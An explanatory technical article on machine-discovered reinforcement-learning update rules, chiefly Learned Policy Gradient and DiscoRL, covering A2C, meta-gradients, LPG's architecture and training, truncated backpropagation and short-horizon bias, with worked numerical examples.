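# Machine-discovered reinforcement-learning update rules: Learned Policy Gradient and DiscoRL

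## What an update rule is, and what it means to learn one

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, which returns a new state and a reward after each action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, and the network's weights, called the agent parameters θ, start out random. An update rule is the procedure that uses the agent's recent experience to change θ.

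Researchers have traditionally designed such rules by hand. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presented Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), in which the rule is also a neural network and an automated search over many agents and environments sets its weights. DiscoRL (2025) applies the idea on a larger scale. In both methods, the search also determines what the agent should learn to predict, which researchers choose themselves when they design a rule by hand.

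### Returns, values and policy gradients

The designer wants the agent to collect a high return, the sum of its rewards over time. Usually the sum is discounted, so a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

An agent in a corridor of three cells can step left or right, and a step left from cell 1 leaves it in place. A step right from cell 3 ends the episode and gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always steps right gets a return of 1 from cell 3, 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1. These numbers are the policy's value function, which is the expected return from each state. An agent that chooses its direction by coin flip takes longer to get out on average, so its values are lower, at about 0.429, 0.524 and 0.736 for cells 1, 2 and 3.

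An agent has to estimate these numbers. It could wait until each episode ends and average the returns it saw, which is accurate in the long run but noisy. Or it can bootstrap, which means building the target for one prediction partly from its own predictions for later steps. The simplest bootstrapped target for a cell is the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the next cell. Suppose all estimates start at 0, the agent walks right, and each estimate moves all the way to its target. The first walk changes only cell 3, to 1. The second changes cell 2 to 0.9, and the third changes cell 1 to 0.81, so information about the exit moves back one cell per episode. A rule can also add up several real rewards before it uses an estimate. A parameter λ blends the short and long versions, ranging from λ = 0, which bootstraps at every step, to λ = 1, which never bootstraps.

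Values alone do not change behaviour, so many algorithms use a policy gradient, an estimate of the direction in which to move θ to raise the expected return. The oldest form, REINFORCE, raises each chosen action's log-probability in proportion to the return that followed. In the corridor no return is negative, so REINFORCE makes every action in a successful episode more likely, including steps to the left, and favours steps to the right only on average over many episodes. Subtracting the value of the state removes much of this noise. For the coin-flipping agent in cell 2, a step right leads to a target of 0.9 × 0.736 = 0.662, which is 0.138 above the cell's value of 0.524. A step left leads to 0.386, which is 0.138 below it. This difference is the action's advantage, and the update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

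### A2C as an update rule

Advantage actor-critic, or A2C, combines all of these parts. It descends from an algorithm that Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) described in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where several copies of the agent gather experience in parallel and update shared weights whenever they are ready. A2C is the synchronous version: as OpenAI explained when it released an implementation, the algorithm waits for every copy to finish its stretch of experience and then averages over all of them. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, write the direction of its update as a sum of three terms:

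(g − v(S)) ∇log π(A|S) + b (g − v(S)) ∇v(S) + c ∇H(π)

Here S is the state, A the action, π the policy, v the agent's value estimate and g the target return, usually bootstrapped. The gradients ∇ are with respect to θ. The first term is the policy gradient, multiplied by the advantage. The second moves the value estimate towards g. The third raises the policy's entropy H, or randomness, so that the agent does not settle on one action too early. The weights b and c balance the three terms.

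Every update rule, including A2C, fits a general form that Xu and colleagues use: θ′ = θ + f(τ, θ, η), where τ is a stretch of experience and η is the settings that determine the function f. In A2C, people choose the shape of f, and η is a few numbers such as γ, λ, b and c. Learning an update rule means letting an optimiser choose η. The more of f that η controls, the more of the algorithm the optimiser decides. In LPG, η is all the weights of a neural network, and these weights are the rule parameters.

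### Two loops, and two uses of the reward

Learning then happens in two nested loops. The inner loop is one agent's lifetime, from its random initial parameters θ₀ to its last update θ_N, and in it the rule changes θ. The outer loop is meta-training, which changes η so that agents using the rule end up with more return. Oh and colleagues state the outer objective as

η* = arg max over η of E[G],

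where G is the expected return of the agent with parameters θ_N, and the average runs over training environments and over random initial agents. When meta-training ends, the experimenters freeze η. A new agent in a new environment starts from random θ and learns from the frozen rule alone.

The designer's reward enters this scheme twice. In the inner loop, the rule takes it as an input at each time step, along with other inputs such as the probability of the chosen action. In the outer loop, it is the score the optimiser uses to select η. Only the outer loop has a step that increases return by construction, and that step no longer runs once η is frozen.

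If the designer of the corridor changes the reward at the exit from 1 to −1, every return that includes it changes sign. It follows directly from A2C's formula that the policy term then makes the actions leading to the exit less likely. A learned rule instead receives the −1 as an input to a network, and nothing in the network's structure requires a lower reward to make an action less likely. With random weights η, the same network would change θ in ways unrelated to return. If the rule responds correctly, it is because meta-training favoured weights that did so in the training environments. Some hand-designed rules come with proofs about where their updates lead, but those proofs depend on the formula that the network replaces.

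An early system, *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018), showed that the two roles can be separated. It learned a loss function, a formula whose gradient changes the policy. In four of its simulated robot tasks, the frozen loss took in states, actions, end-of-episode flags and action probabilities, but not the reward, which was used only in the outer loop to score each candidate loss. New agents trained with this loss still learned faster than agents trained with PPO, a standard hand-designed policy-gradient method that did use the reward. This worked because the tasks resembled those of meta-training so closely that the observations alone were enough to determine which behaviour would earn reward. In another task, the same robot body had to hop forwards in some environments and backwards in others, with no visible difference between them, so the experimenters had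 to add the reward to the loss's inputs.

### From tuned discounts to learned losses

The idea of improving a learning procedure by learning is much older than these systems. Jürgen Schmidhuber applied genetic programming to itself in 1987, and Richard Sutton in 1992 used gradients to adapt learning rates in supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, Xu and colleagues used the technique to tune γ and λ while a single agent was learning. Their agent updates θ on one stretch of experience, and the algorithm then scores the new parameters θ′ on the next stretch. Because θ′ depends on η through the update, the chain rule gives the derivative of the score J′ with respect to η:

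∂J′/∂η = (∂J′/∂θ′)(dθ′/dη)

This is a meta-gradient, and following it shifts γ and λ towards settings whose updates work better. The score itself needs a discount factor, which people fix in advance.

The method did well on 57 Atari games, though part of its margin came from a weak baseline. With the usual γ of 0.99, the baseline's median score was 144.4% of human performance, and tuning γ with meta-gradients raised it to 233.2%. But setting γ to 0.995 by hand lifted the baseline to 211.9%, and the best meta-gradient agent then reached 292.9%. Those figures come from episodes that start at points sampled from human play. When episodes started with a random number of idle moves instead, the gap at 0.995 was smaller, with the baseline at 257.1% and the meta-gradient agent at 287.6%. The method also depended on feeding the tuned numbers into the agent's network. Without that input the median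 fell to 183%, below the hand-tuned baseline, plausibly because the value estimates lagged behind a shifting target.

The meta-gradient in the Atari runs covered only the immediate effect of one update, which *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as the usual practice in single-lifetime work. The outer score can also be misleading. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (2022) reports a chain task in which the discount starts too low for an agent to learn the best policy. Standard meta-gradient agents never raised it and settled on a short-sighted policy, while agents with a separate value function for the outer score solved the task.

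*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu et al., 2020) lists several other components for which researchers had used meta-gradients by 2020: extra rewards that the agent gives itself, auxiliary prediction tasks, and corrections for experience that an older policy gathered. Much of this work adapted one agent to one environment, so it did not produce a frozen rule that could be used in another environment.

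Portable rules came from a parallel line of work that learned the loss over many lifetimes. The outer loop of Evolved Policy Gradients is a form of evolution that adds random noise to the weights of the loss, trains a complete agent with each noisy copy, and moves the weights towards the copies whose agents finished with high return. Houthooft and colleagues ran 256 such agents at a time for 5,000 rounds, blending in a hand-written policy-gradient loss for the first 500 to get the process started. A loss evolved on a simulated ant with goals to its right could also train new ants to reach goals on the left. But on a hopping robot, a loss evolved for lifetimes of 128 updates made performance decline and then collapse when learning continued to 1,536 updates. Houthooft and colleagues fixed this by changing meta-training so that agents started from partly trained policies. The 2023 survey *Evolutionary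 Reinforcement Learning* describes the method as effective only for a small family of tasks at a time.

*Meta Learning via Learned Loss* (Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2019) used meta-gradients instead of evolution. On two simulated control tasks, its method, ML³, needed on average a fifth as many samples as PPO to reach 80% of task performance. The test tasks were new goals for the same two bodies, so the result is little evidence of transfer to a different problem.

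*Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives* (Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2019) used a method called MetaGenRL to train one loss on a population of 20 agents spread over different environments. The loss is a recurrent network that runs backwards over an episode, so its output for an action can depend on what came later. After meta-training on a running robot (Cheetah) and a lunar lander, the loss was frozen and used to train new agents on a one-legged hopper that was not part of meta-training. These agents reached a mean return of 2,363, compared with 1,894 for PPO, 8 for Evolved Policy Gradients and 5 for RL². RL² has no separate update rule because its recurrent policy learns through changes in its activations.

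Transfer in other directions was poorer. A MetaGenRL loss trained on Cheetah and Hopper scored 18 on the unseen lander, compared with 187 for PPO, and adding two more training environments lowered its score there to −148. The learned loss also depended on a human concept, because its inputs included value estimates from a critic, a second network trained by ordinary bootstrapping. When Kirsch and colleagues withheld those estimates from the loss, new agents made no meaningful progress.

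Oh and colleagues compare these methods with LPG in a table of what each one learns and where it was tested. The version below leaves out RL² and adds each frozen rule's inputs, as given in the paper that introduced it.

| Method | What meta-training learns | Outer search | Reward as input | Value function as input | Test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved Policy Gradients | policy loss | evolution | only in some tasks | no | similar simulated robot tasks |
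| ML³ | policy loss | meta-gradient | no | no | similar simulated robot tasks |
| MetaGenRL | policy loss | meta-gradient | yes | yes | unseen simulated robot tasks |
| LPG | policy update and prediction targets | meta-gradient | yes | no | unseen Atari games |

The listed inputs to the loss in Evolved Policy Gradients and ML³ do not include a value function, so Oh and colleagues' claim that all earlier attempts relied on value functions is too broad. The claim holds for MetaGenRL, the only earlier method in the table whose rule had transferred to clearly different environments.

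LPG replaces the value function with a vector of 30 numbers that have no preassigned meaning. The agent outputs this vector alongside its policy, and the rule supplies targets for both. The vector's targets determine what its numbers come to represent. This makes the prediction harder to check than a value estimate. In the corridor, the correct value of cell 1 is 0.81 for an agent that always steps right, but there is no such correct answer for the vector. Meta-training evaluates the vector only by the return of the agents that learn it.

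## How Learned Policy Gradient turns experience into an update

For each state s, an LPG agent outputs a policy π(a|s) and a prediction y(s). The prediction is 30 positive numbers that sum to 1, so it has the form of a probability distribution. In the simplest agents, θ is a table with separate entries for π and y in every state, while the other agents compute both with a neural network.

### From 20 steps of experience to two targets

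During meta-training, Oh and colleagues ran 64 copies of each agent's environment in parallel and updated θ after every 20 time steps, so one update used 1,280 steps of experience. For each step t, the rule receives

x_t = [r_t, d_t, γ, π(a_t|s_t), y(s_t), y(s_{t+1})]

Here r is the reward and π(a_t|s_t) is the probability that the policy assigned to the chosen action. The flag d is 0 at the end of an episode. The last two entries are the agent's predictions for the current state and the next one.

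A small network φ, with a layer of 16 units followed by a layer of one, first compresses each of the two prediction vectors to a single number, using the same weights for both. The main part of the rule, an LSTM (long short-term memory network) with 256 units, then receives six numbers per step. An LSTM processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps an internal state that carries information from the elements it has already processed. This one works backwards from step 20 to step 1. At each step it outputs π̂, a number that can be positive or negative, and ŷ, a target distribution for the agent's prediction.

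The LSTM processes the steps backwards because an action's consequences come after it. When the LSTM reaches step 5, its state can hold a summary of the rewards from steps 6 to 20. Code for A2C usually computes returns in the same order, since each return is a reward plus γ times the return that follows. At step 20, which the LSTM processes first, its only information about the rest of the episode comes from the prediction for the next state.

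LPG's segments have a fixed length, so an episode may end partway through the 20 steps. The actor-critic in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by updating early when it reaches a terminal state. If an episode ends at step 12, LPG's LSTM, which runs backward, processes steps 13 to 20 of the new episode first. It would then carry information about those steps into its outputs for steps 1 to 12, although no action in the old episode caused the later rewards. Oh and colleagues therefore reset the LSTM's state at terminal states. They report that in preliminary experiments this improved performance in new environments, because it made patterns specific to the training environments harder to exploit.

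### The update equation

The rule's outputs do not change θ directly. They enter a fixed formula, which gives the direction of the update:

Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − α_y ∇KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)]

E is the average over the steps of experience, and α_y is a weight that balances the two terms. The gradient is computed with ŷ held constant, as is usual for targets.

The first term has the same form as the policy term in A2C, with π̂ in place of the advantage. For example, an agent with two available actions might choose one that has probability 0.6, and the rule might output π̂ = 0.5. The policy computes its probabilities from scores called logits, and the derivative of log π(a|s) with respect to the chosen action's logit is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The update raises that logit by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 times the learning rate and lowers the other action's logit by the same amount. With a learning rate of 1, the chosen action's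 probability rises from 0.6 to about 0.69. If π̂ were −0.5, it would fall to about 0.50.

Because of the factor 1 − π(a|s), the same π̂ changes the logit less when the action is already likely. At a probability of 0.95, π̂ = 0.5 would move the logit by only 0.025. But the rule takes this probability as an input, so meta-training can produce a rule that compensates with a larger π̂.

The second term moves the prediction towards its target. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. For a prediction with two categories instead of 30, let y = (0.7, 0.3) and ŷ = (0.4, 0.6). Then

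KL(y ‖ ŷ) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.6) ≈ 0.392 − 0.208 = 0.184

The derivative of this quantity is about 0.263 for the first category's logit and −0.263 for the second's. With a learning rate of 1 and α_y = 0.5, the value Oh and colleagues used on Atari, the update changes y to about (0.64, 0.36), roughly a fifth of the way to the target.

The learning rate of 1 is only for illustration. For tabular agents in the simplest tasks, the search covered rates of 20, 40 and 80, probably because averaging over 1,280 steps leaves each table entry with a very small gradient. The Atari networks used a different optimiser and a rate of 0.0005.

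On Atari, Oh and colleagues also gave the agent a third output, f(s), trained to predict π̂, and replaced π̂ in the first term of the formula with π̂ − f(s). If the rule usually outputs about 0.2 in some state, an action with π̂ = 0.5 then counts as 0.3. This is like subtracting a state's value from a return, except that f predicts the learned rule's output instead of future reward. The change improved performance slightly.

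### Why the prediction has no effect at first

Suppose again that θ is a table, as it was in nine of the 15 training environments. The second term of the update then changes only the entries for y. The agent chooses actions from π, so changing y alone does not affect its behaviour. The new y can affect behaviour only at a later update, when the rule takes it as input and outputs a different π̂ as a result. In an agent whose two outputs share network layers, training y also changes π through the shared weights, but nothing ensures that this side effect is helpful.

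For y to be useful, two parts of the rule have to fit together. The part that produces ŷ must make y carry information about the future, and the part that takes y as input must turn that information into a suitable π̂. The designer of A2C specifies both, by defining v as the expected return and then subtracting it from the observed return. Meta-training instead starts with random weights in both parts. While the rule does not use y, changing ŷ has no effect on any agent's return, so the outer loop has no signal for improving ŷ. Using y also does little to improve returns while ŷ is arbitrary, because y is then little better than noise. Meta-training has to build on the small influence that random weights give y over π̂.

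The agents needed y because most training episodes were longer than a 20-step segment. One of the training tasks is a chain of up to 50 steps in which the first action decides whether the reward at the end is 1 or −1. In a 50-step chain, the segment that contains the first action does not contain the final reward. Information about that reward has to travel back through y, by at most 20 steps per update, so it needs at least three updates to reach the first action. Until then, π̂ for that action cannot reflect whether it was the right choice. Some versions also give random rewards of 1 and −1 along the way, unrelated to the agent's actions.

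An experiment by Oh and colleagues supports the view that inventing the prediction is the hard part. They meta-trained a variant, LPG-V, in which the agent learned an ordinary value function by a standard hand-designed method, so meta-training had to discover only the policy update. Meta-training was stable without the extra penalty terms that full LPG needed, but the resulting rule performed worse than full LPG in these environments.

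### What the rule has no access to

The rule's inputs don't include the observation or the identity of the action. In the corridor, the rule receives the probability of the action the agent took, but not whether that action was "left" or "right" or which cell the agent was in. The agent's own parameters handle the observation and the action's identity. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients through a network, turns π̂ and ŷ into changes to whatever weights the agent has.

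The same η can therefore update agents with different numbers of actions and different architectures. Agents had nine or 18 actions in the training grid worlds and two in the chains. Some used an integer to look up a row in a table, and others processed a grid of bits with a convolutional network. The rule needs no change for an Atari agent that takes screen images as input, because the rule still gets the same six kinds of input. With continuous actions, however, such as the torque on a robot's joint, π(a|s) is a probability density, so this input can be greater than 1, which never happens in discrete tasks.

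Leaving out the actions also prevents one kind of overfitting. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two-armed slot machines whose first arm pays much more on average in every training task. A recurrent policy like that of RL² learns to choose the first arm at once, whatever rewards it receives, which is the best behaviour on the training tasks but fails completely if the second arm is better. LPG cannot encode this preference because its inputs do not distinguish the arms. If the arms are swapped, an agent with random initial weights learns in the same way on average, with the roles of the arms exchanged. Kirsch and colleagues call this invariance to permutations, and it holds for the order of the agent's inputs as well as its actions.

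The design does not make the rule invariant to reward scale. Rewards enter as plain numbers, and every nonzero reward in the training tasks was 1 or −1. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes A2C's advantages ten times larger once its value estimates have adjusted. The learned rule, however, receives inputs far outside its meta-training range, and its architecture does not guarantee any particular response. The rule can also specialise in other features of the training tasks, such as how often rewards arrive or how long episodes last.

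LPG's outputs depend only on the current segment, so the rule also has no direct information about how long an agent has been learning or how much of its lifetime remains. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, added the elapsed fraction of the lifetime and the logarithm of its total length to the inputs. Under ordinary LPG, an agent's policy lost its randomness on the same schedule whether the lifetime was short or long. With the extra inputs, the policy stayed random for longer in long lifetimes, and agents finished with higher returns on held-out grid worlds at every length tested. In one task with sparse rewards, they reached the maximum in an eighth of the training steps that LPG needed. Both rules in this comparison came from an evolutionary search. When Jackson and colleagues instead meta-trained the new version with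 meta-gradients, as in the original LPG, it did not adapt to the length of the lifetime.

### A2C written in the same form

A2C is a useful test of what LPG's formula can express. Give the agent in the corridor a prediction with two categories, y = (v, 1 − v), where v is its value estimate. This is possible because all values in the corridor lie between 0 and 1. The network φ only has to pass v on. As the LSTM works backwards, it can build the bootstrapped return with

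g_t = r_t + γ d_t g_{t+1}

starting from the value estimate of the state after the last step. Where an episode ends, d is 0 and the return is just the reward. The rule then outputs π̂ = g − v. If a segment ends with the coin-flipping agent stepping right from cell 2, then g = 0.662, v = 0.524 and π̂ = 0.138, which is the advantage that A2C would use.

LPG's formula has no separate entropy term like A2C's, but the rule can add −c log π(a|s) to π̂. Averaged over the actions the policy might choose, this adds exactly c∇H to the update. An action with probability 0.1 gets a bonus of 2.30c and one with probability 0.9 gets 0.11c, so the update pushes the policy towards its rarer actions.

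To reproduce A2C's value update, the rule can compute the target ŷ by taking the log-odds of the current estimate, ln(v/(1 − v)), adding the error g − v, and converting the sum back to a probability. In the example from cell 2, this gives ŷ ≈ (0.558, 0.442). The second term of the update then equals α_y (g − v)∇v, which is A2C's value update with α_y as the weight b. The simpler target ŷ = (g, 1 − g) would lead to a different estimate when the targets vary, because the KL term does not settle on their mean. If g is 0.9 in four cases out of five and 0.1 in the fifth, the squared error behind A2C's value update settles on the mean, 0.74, whereas KL(y ‖ ŷ) settles on about 0.79. An LSTM would only approximate these formulas, but every quantity in them is available from its inputs.

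The form of LPG, which uses 30 categories, is partly inspired by methods such as C51, a hand-designed algorithm that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of its mean. Unlike LPG's categories, each category in C51 has a fixed return attached, and *Plasticine* (2025) describes how these returns are equally spaced between a minimum and a maximum. When a target falls between two of these values, C51 divides the probability between them, as *Stop Regressing* (2024) explains. For example, with 30 values from 0 to 1, a return of 0.662 would put about 0.80 on the 20th value and 0.20 on the 21st.

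LPG puts the prediction first in its KL divergence, while *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives C51's loss as KL(ŷ ‖ y), with the target first. In the earlier example, C51's order gives 0.192 instead of 0.184. The difference becomes serious when a target has zeros, because LPG's divergence is infinite if ŷ gives no probability to a category that has a positive probability under y. A C51 target with all its probability on two categories would therefore need some smoothing first.

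Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023) also state in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* that LPG's form can represent A2C but not PPO. PPO goes over the same experience several times in small batches and removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far from what it was when the agent collected the data. LPG's inputs contain only one probability for each action, so the rule cannot compute how far that probability has moved. Although LPG can represent A2C, meta-training may not find it or an equivalent rule.

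### What people still chose

Oh and colleagues chose a categorical prediction and a KL divergence, though they note that their framework requires neither. When they replaced both with an unrestricted vector and a squared distance, meta-training became unstable and the resulting rules did worse. People also set the size of y, the length of the segments and, for each new environment, the learning rate and α_y.

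The log-probability gradient is a stronger restriction. Apart from side effects through shared weights, the policy can change only by making a chosen action more or less likely, and π̂ determines the direction and size of that change. The restriction rules out many useless updates that a network with direct control of θ could make, but the sign of π̂ still depends on the weights η.

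## How the rule itself is trained through the agents' learning

The outer objective of Oh and colleagues is J(θ_N), the expected discounted return of an agent after the last of its N updates, averaged over training environments ℰ and initial parameters θ₀. Rewards from earlier in the agent's lifetime do not count, so an agent that plays badly for 2,000 updates scores as high as one that plays well from the start if both play equally well after the last update.

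### The meta-gradient through two updates

The return depends on η only through θ_N, which is the result of many updates that each used η. Write update i as θ_{i+1} = θ_i + f_i, where f_i = f(τ_i, θ_i, η) is the change that the rule makes after a stretch of experience τ_i. In a lifetime of two updates,

θ₁ = θ₀ + f₀ and θ₂ = θ₁ + f₁

The initial parameters do not depend on η, so dθ₁/dη = ∂f₀/∂η. The second update depends on η both directly and through θ₁, which gives

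dθ₂/dη = ∂f₁/∂η + ∂f₀/∂η + (∂f₁/∂θ₁)(∂f₀/∂η)

The meta-gradient is dJ/dη = (∂J/∂θ₂)(dθ₂/dη). In dθ₂/dη, the terms ∂f₁/∂η and ∂f₀/∂η are the direct effects of η on the two updates. The product term is an indirect effect, because changing the first update changes θ₁, which in turn changes the second update.

In a tabular LPG agent, a prediction target can affect the return only by changing a prediction that later changes the policy. Suppose a toy agent has one prediction y and one policy parameter x, where a higher x means a higher return. Its rule has two weights, u and w, and each update adds u·y to x and w·r to y, where r is the reward. If x and y start at 0 and r is 1, the first update leaves x at 0 and changes y to w. The second update changes x to uw, so dx/dw = u and dx/du = w. Because x is still 0 after the first update for any value of w, a meta-gradient through only that update could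 not train how the rule changes the prediction.

The toy agent also shows why meta-training is slow to start. If u and w are both 0.01, the derivatives are only 0.01, and if both are 0, the derivatives are 0 too. Since only the product uw matters, training can make both weights positive or both negative. If both are negative, y tracks the reward with its sign reversed, but the agent learns just as well.

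For longer lifetimes, the same step repeats:

dθ_{i+1}/dη = (I + ∂f_i/∂θ_i)(dθ_i/dη) + ∂f_i/∂η

The effect of the first update on θ_N therefore passes through N − 1 matrices of the form I + ∂f/∂θ. If each of 2,340 such matrices stretched a vector by 1%, their product would stretch it by a factor of about 10 billion. If each shrank it by 1%, almost nothing would remain. *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) lists exploding gradients, vanishing gradients and chaotic objectives on which gradient methods fail among the difficulties of differentiating through long sequences of updates.

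The last ingredient, ∂J/∂θ_N, is an ordinary policy gradient. In its simplest form, the change to η is

Δη ∝ E[G ∇_η log π_{θ_N}(a|s)]

where G is the return and ∇_η runs back through all the updates. This formula treats the experience in each update as fixed, although the agent's own policy gathered it. If a change in η made the early policy explore more, later updates would have more informative experience to work with, but the formula has no term for that benefit.

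### LPG's training run

Oh and colleagues ran 960 lifetimes in parallel, each with its own agent in one of 15 toy environments. Every agent made K = 5 updates with the current rule, and the system computed a meta-gradient through those updates. The Adam optimiser then adjusted the rule's parameters, η, using the meta-gradient averaged over all 960 lifetimes, and the agents continued learning from where they were, using the new rule. Whenever a lifetime ended, a fresh agent started in a newly sampled environment.

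The run used about 10^10 environment steps and took about 24 hours on a 16-core TPU-v2, a Google chip for machine learning. Each change to η took 960 × 5 × 1,280 steps, or about 6.1 million, so the final rule came from about 1,600 changes. The total allows about 10.4 million steps for each of the 960 parallel lifetimes, but lifetimes in the five grid worlds with random object positions last 30 million steps. Unless the paper counts steps differently in the two places, no agent in those environments reached the end of its lifetime.

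To reduce noise, Oh and colleagues replaced the simple formula for Δη with A2C, which requires value functions. They trained these separately and used them only to compute the meta-gradient. These human-designed value functions therefore helped to select the rule, but the rule does not receive their values during or after meta-training, so what to predict still has to be discovered.

They also added four regularisers, extra terms that stabilise training:

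E[G ∇_η log π_{θ_N}(a|s) + β₀ ∇_η H(π_{θ_N}) + β₁ ∇_η H(y_{θ_N}) − β₂ ∇_η ‖π̂‖² − β₃ ∇_η ‖ŷ‖²]

The weight β₀ was 0.01 or 0.02, chosen at random for each lifetime, and the other three were 0.001. The terms with H favour rules that keep the agents' policies and predictions from becoming too certain, and the last two penalise aggressive updates. For ŷ, a distribution over 30 categories, the squared length is lowest (1/30) when all categories are equally likely and highest (1) when one category has all the probability, so the penalty favours spread-out targets. All four terms act on η, so the agents themselves have no entropy bonus. The outer loop therefore maximises a mixture of return and these terms.

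The agents' learning rates caused another problem. With plain gradient descent, the policy's change depends on the product of the learning rate and π̂. If the learning rate in one environment is twice as high as it should be, the best π̂ for that environment is half as large as for the others. The rule's inputs do not identify the environment, so updates from that environment and from the others push η in opposite directions. The right learning rate for each environment also changes as η changes, so the experimenters could not set it in advance.

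They used a bandit instead, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. At the start of each lifetime it picks a learning rate and a prediction weight α_y, together called α, with probability

p(α|ℰ) ∝ exp[(R + 0.2/√n)/0.1]

R is the average final return of the last ten lifetimes with that setting in that environment, and n is the number of such lifetimes so far. If two settings have been tried equally often, one with an R higher by 0.1 is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The term 0.2/√n favours settings with few trials. The bandit changes the objective to the return that a rule can produce with the best α for each environment. No bandit chooses α for a frozen rule, so its performance in a new environment depends on how well people choose α.

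The system restarted an agent's lifetime whenever its policy's entropy fell to 0, meaning the agent had become deterministic. Early in meta-training, the update rule was still nearly random and tended to make agents diverge or become deterministic, which eventually made the meta-gradients explode. A deterministic agent could not recover through the policy term, because the factor 1 − π(a|s) is 0 for the action it always takes. Restarts occurred a few times early in the run and not at all later.

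Oh and colleagues tested which components mattered by removing them and tracking the average normalised return over the 15 training environments. Meta-training became very unstable without the entropy term for y, without the penalties on π̂ and ŷ, or with fixed hyperparameters in place of the bandit. The effect of these components on transfer is less clear, because the comparison covers only the training environments. The comparison also does not vary K, the number of updates in the gradient, and 5 is the only value they list as tried.

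A small independent experiment gives an idea of how much meta-training improves a rule. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) ran DiscoRL's discovery procedure with small agents on 16 artificial games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. He scored new agents on a scale where 0 matches random actions and 1 matches DQN, a hand-designed algorithm. With the rule's initial random weights, agents averaged within 0.01 of 0 in each of three groups of games, which confirms that agents learn almost nothing from an untrained rule of this kind. After 224.8 million steps of meta-training, the group averages were between 0.88 and 0.98. The experiment was a single run, and the agents were scored on the same games used for meta-training.

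### Five updates out of 2,340

The stated objective requires a gradient that runs from θ_N back to θ₀. Because memory is limited, LPG uses truncated backpropagation, and its meta-gradient covers only five updates, or 6,400 environment steps. The table shows that this is a small fraction of an agent's lifetime.

| Training environments | Steps in a lifetime | Updates of θ | Share of lifetime in one window |
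|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular chains | 1 million | about 780 | 0.64% |
| Tabular grid worlds | 3 million | about 2,340 | 0.21% |
| Random grid worlds | 30 million | about 23,400 | 0.02% |

Truncation saves memory and also allows more frequent changes to η. If all 960 lifetimes lasted 3 million steps and each change to η required complete lifetimes, one change would take about 2.9 billion steps. The whole budget of 10^10 steps would then allow three changes instead of 1,600.

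With truncation, each meta-gradient step changes η to raise the agent's return at the end of the current window, treating the parameters at the start of the window as given. Some changes to η, such as those that increase exploration or keep the policy random for longer, can lower return over the next five updates but raise it hundreds of updates later. Such a change improves the stated objective if it raises the final return, but LPG's truncated meta-gradient includes only the initial drop in return.

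The limit applies only to learning time. Within an episode, the outer value functions estimate rewards beyond the end of a 20-step segment, so the meta-gradient can still favour an action whose reward comes much later. But no similar function estimates how much an agent will improve after the window ends.

Within one window, information about a reward can move back through the predictions y by at most 100 steps, while some training episodes last up to 2,000. But y is part of θ, so it carries over from one window to the next. If earlier updates have made y informative about a distant reward, meta-training on a later window can favour rules that use this information or pass it further back. Meta-training can therefore find a bootstrapping step that works over longer distances than any single window covers.

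Changing η during an agent's lifetime causes what Vicol and colleagues call hysteresis. An agent at its 2,000th update has parameters that older versions of the rule produced, so the meta-gradient evaluates the new rule on an agent that this rule might never have produced. Smaller changes to η reduce the mismatch but slow meta-training.

### What a short horizon does to a learned procedure

In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied the effect of truncation in supervised learning, using an outer loop that tuned only a learning rate and momentum. They found that short horizons lead to learning rates that are much too small.

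A problem with two parameters shows how this happens. Let the loss be ½(a² + 0.01b²), starting from a = 0 and b = 10, so the initial loss is 0.5. The gradient for a is noisy, with variance 1, and the gradient for b is exact. After one step with learning rate α, the expected loss is

½[α² + (1 − 0.01α)²]

The best learning rate for a single step is about 0.01, which barely lowers the loss. A rate of 0.5 raises the loss to 0.62, because noise pushes *a* away from its optimum. After 500 steps, however, the expected loss is 0.455 at a rate of 0.01 and only 0.170 at 0.5, because the higher rate has brought *b* most of the way to its optimum. Nearly all of the remaining 0.170 comes from noise in *a*, and a final phase with a low rate would remove most of it.

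Wu and colleagues compared schedules on a version of this problem with 1,000 parameters and 250 steps. The greedy schedule, which minimised the loss one step ahead, finished with a loss of 63.86. The best fixed settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the final loss reached 4.25. In their analysis, the bias disappears if the gradients are exact or if all directions are equally steep and equally noisy, because greedy learning rates are then optimal.

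The same pattern appeared in a small network that classified handwritten digits. A schedule optimised over 100 steps gave a training loss at step 20,000 more than a thousand times as high as one optimised over all 20,000 steps, although the classification errors differed less drastically. Another test adjusted the learning rate during training by looking five steps ahead, the same number of updates as in LPG's window. The rate quickly fell to a very small value wherever it started, and learning slowed.

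Wu and colleagues warn that an entire learned algorithm can contain an implicit learning-rate schedule with the same flaw. In LPG, the size of π̂ acts as a learning rate. The rule takes the probability of the chosen action as an input, so it can shrink π̂ as an agent's policy becomes more certain.

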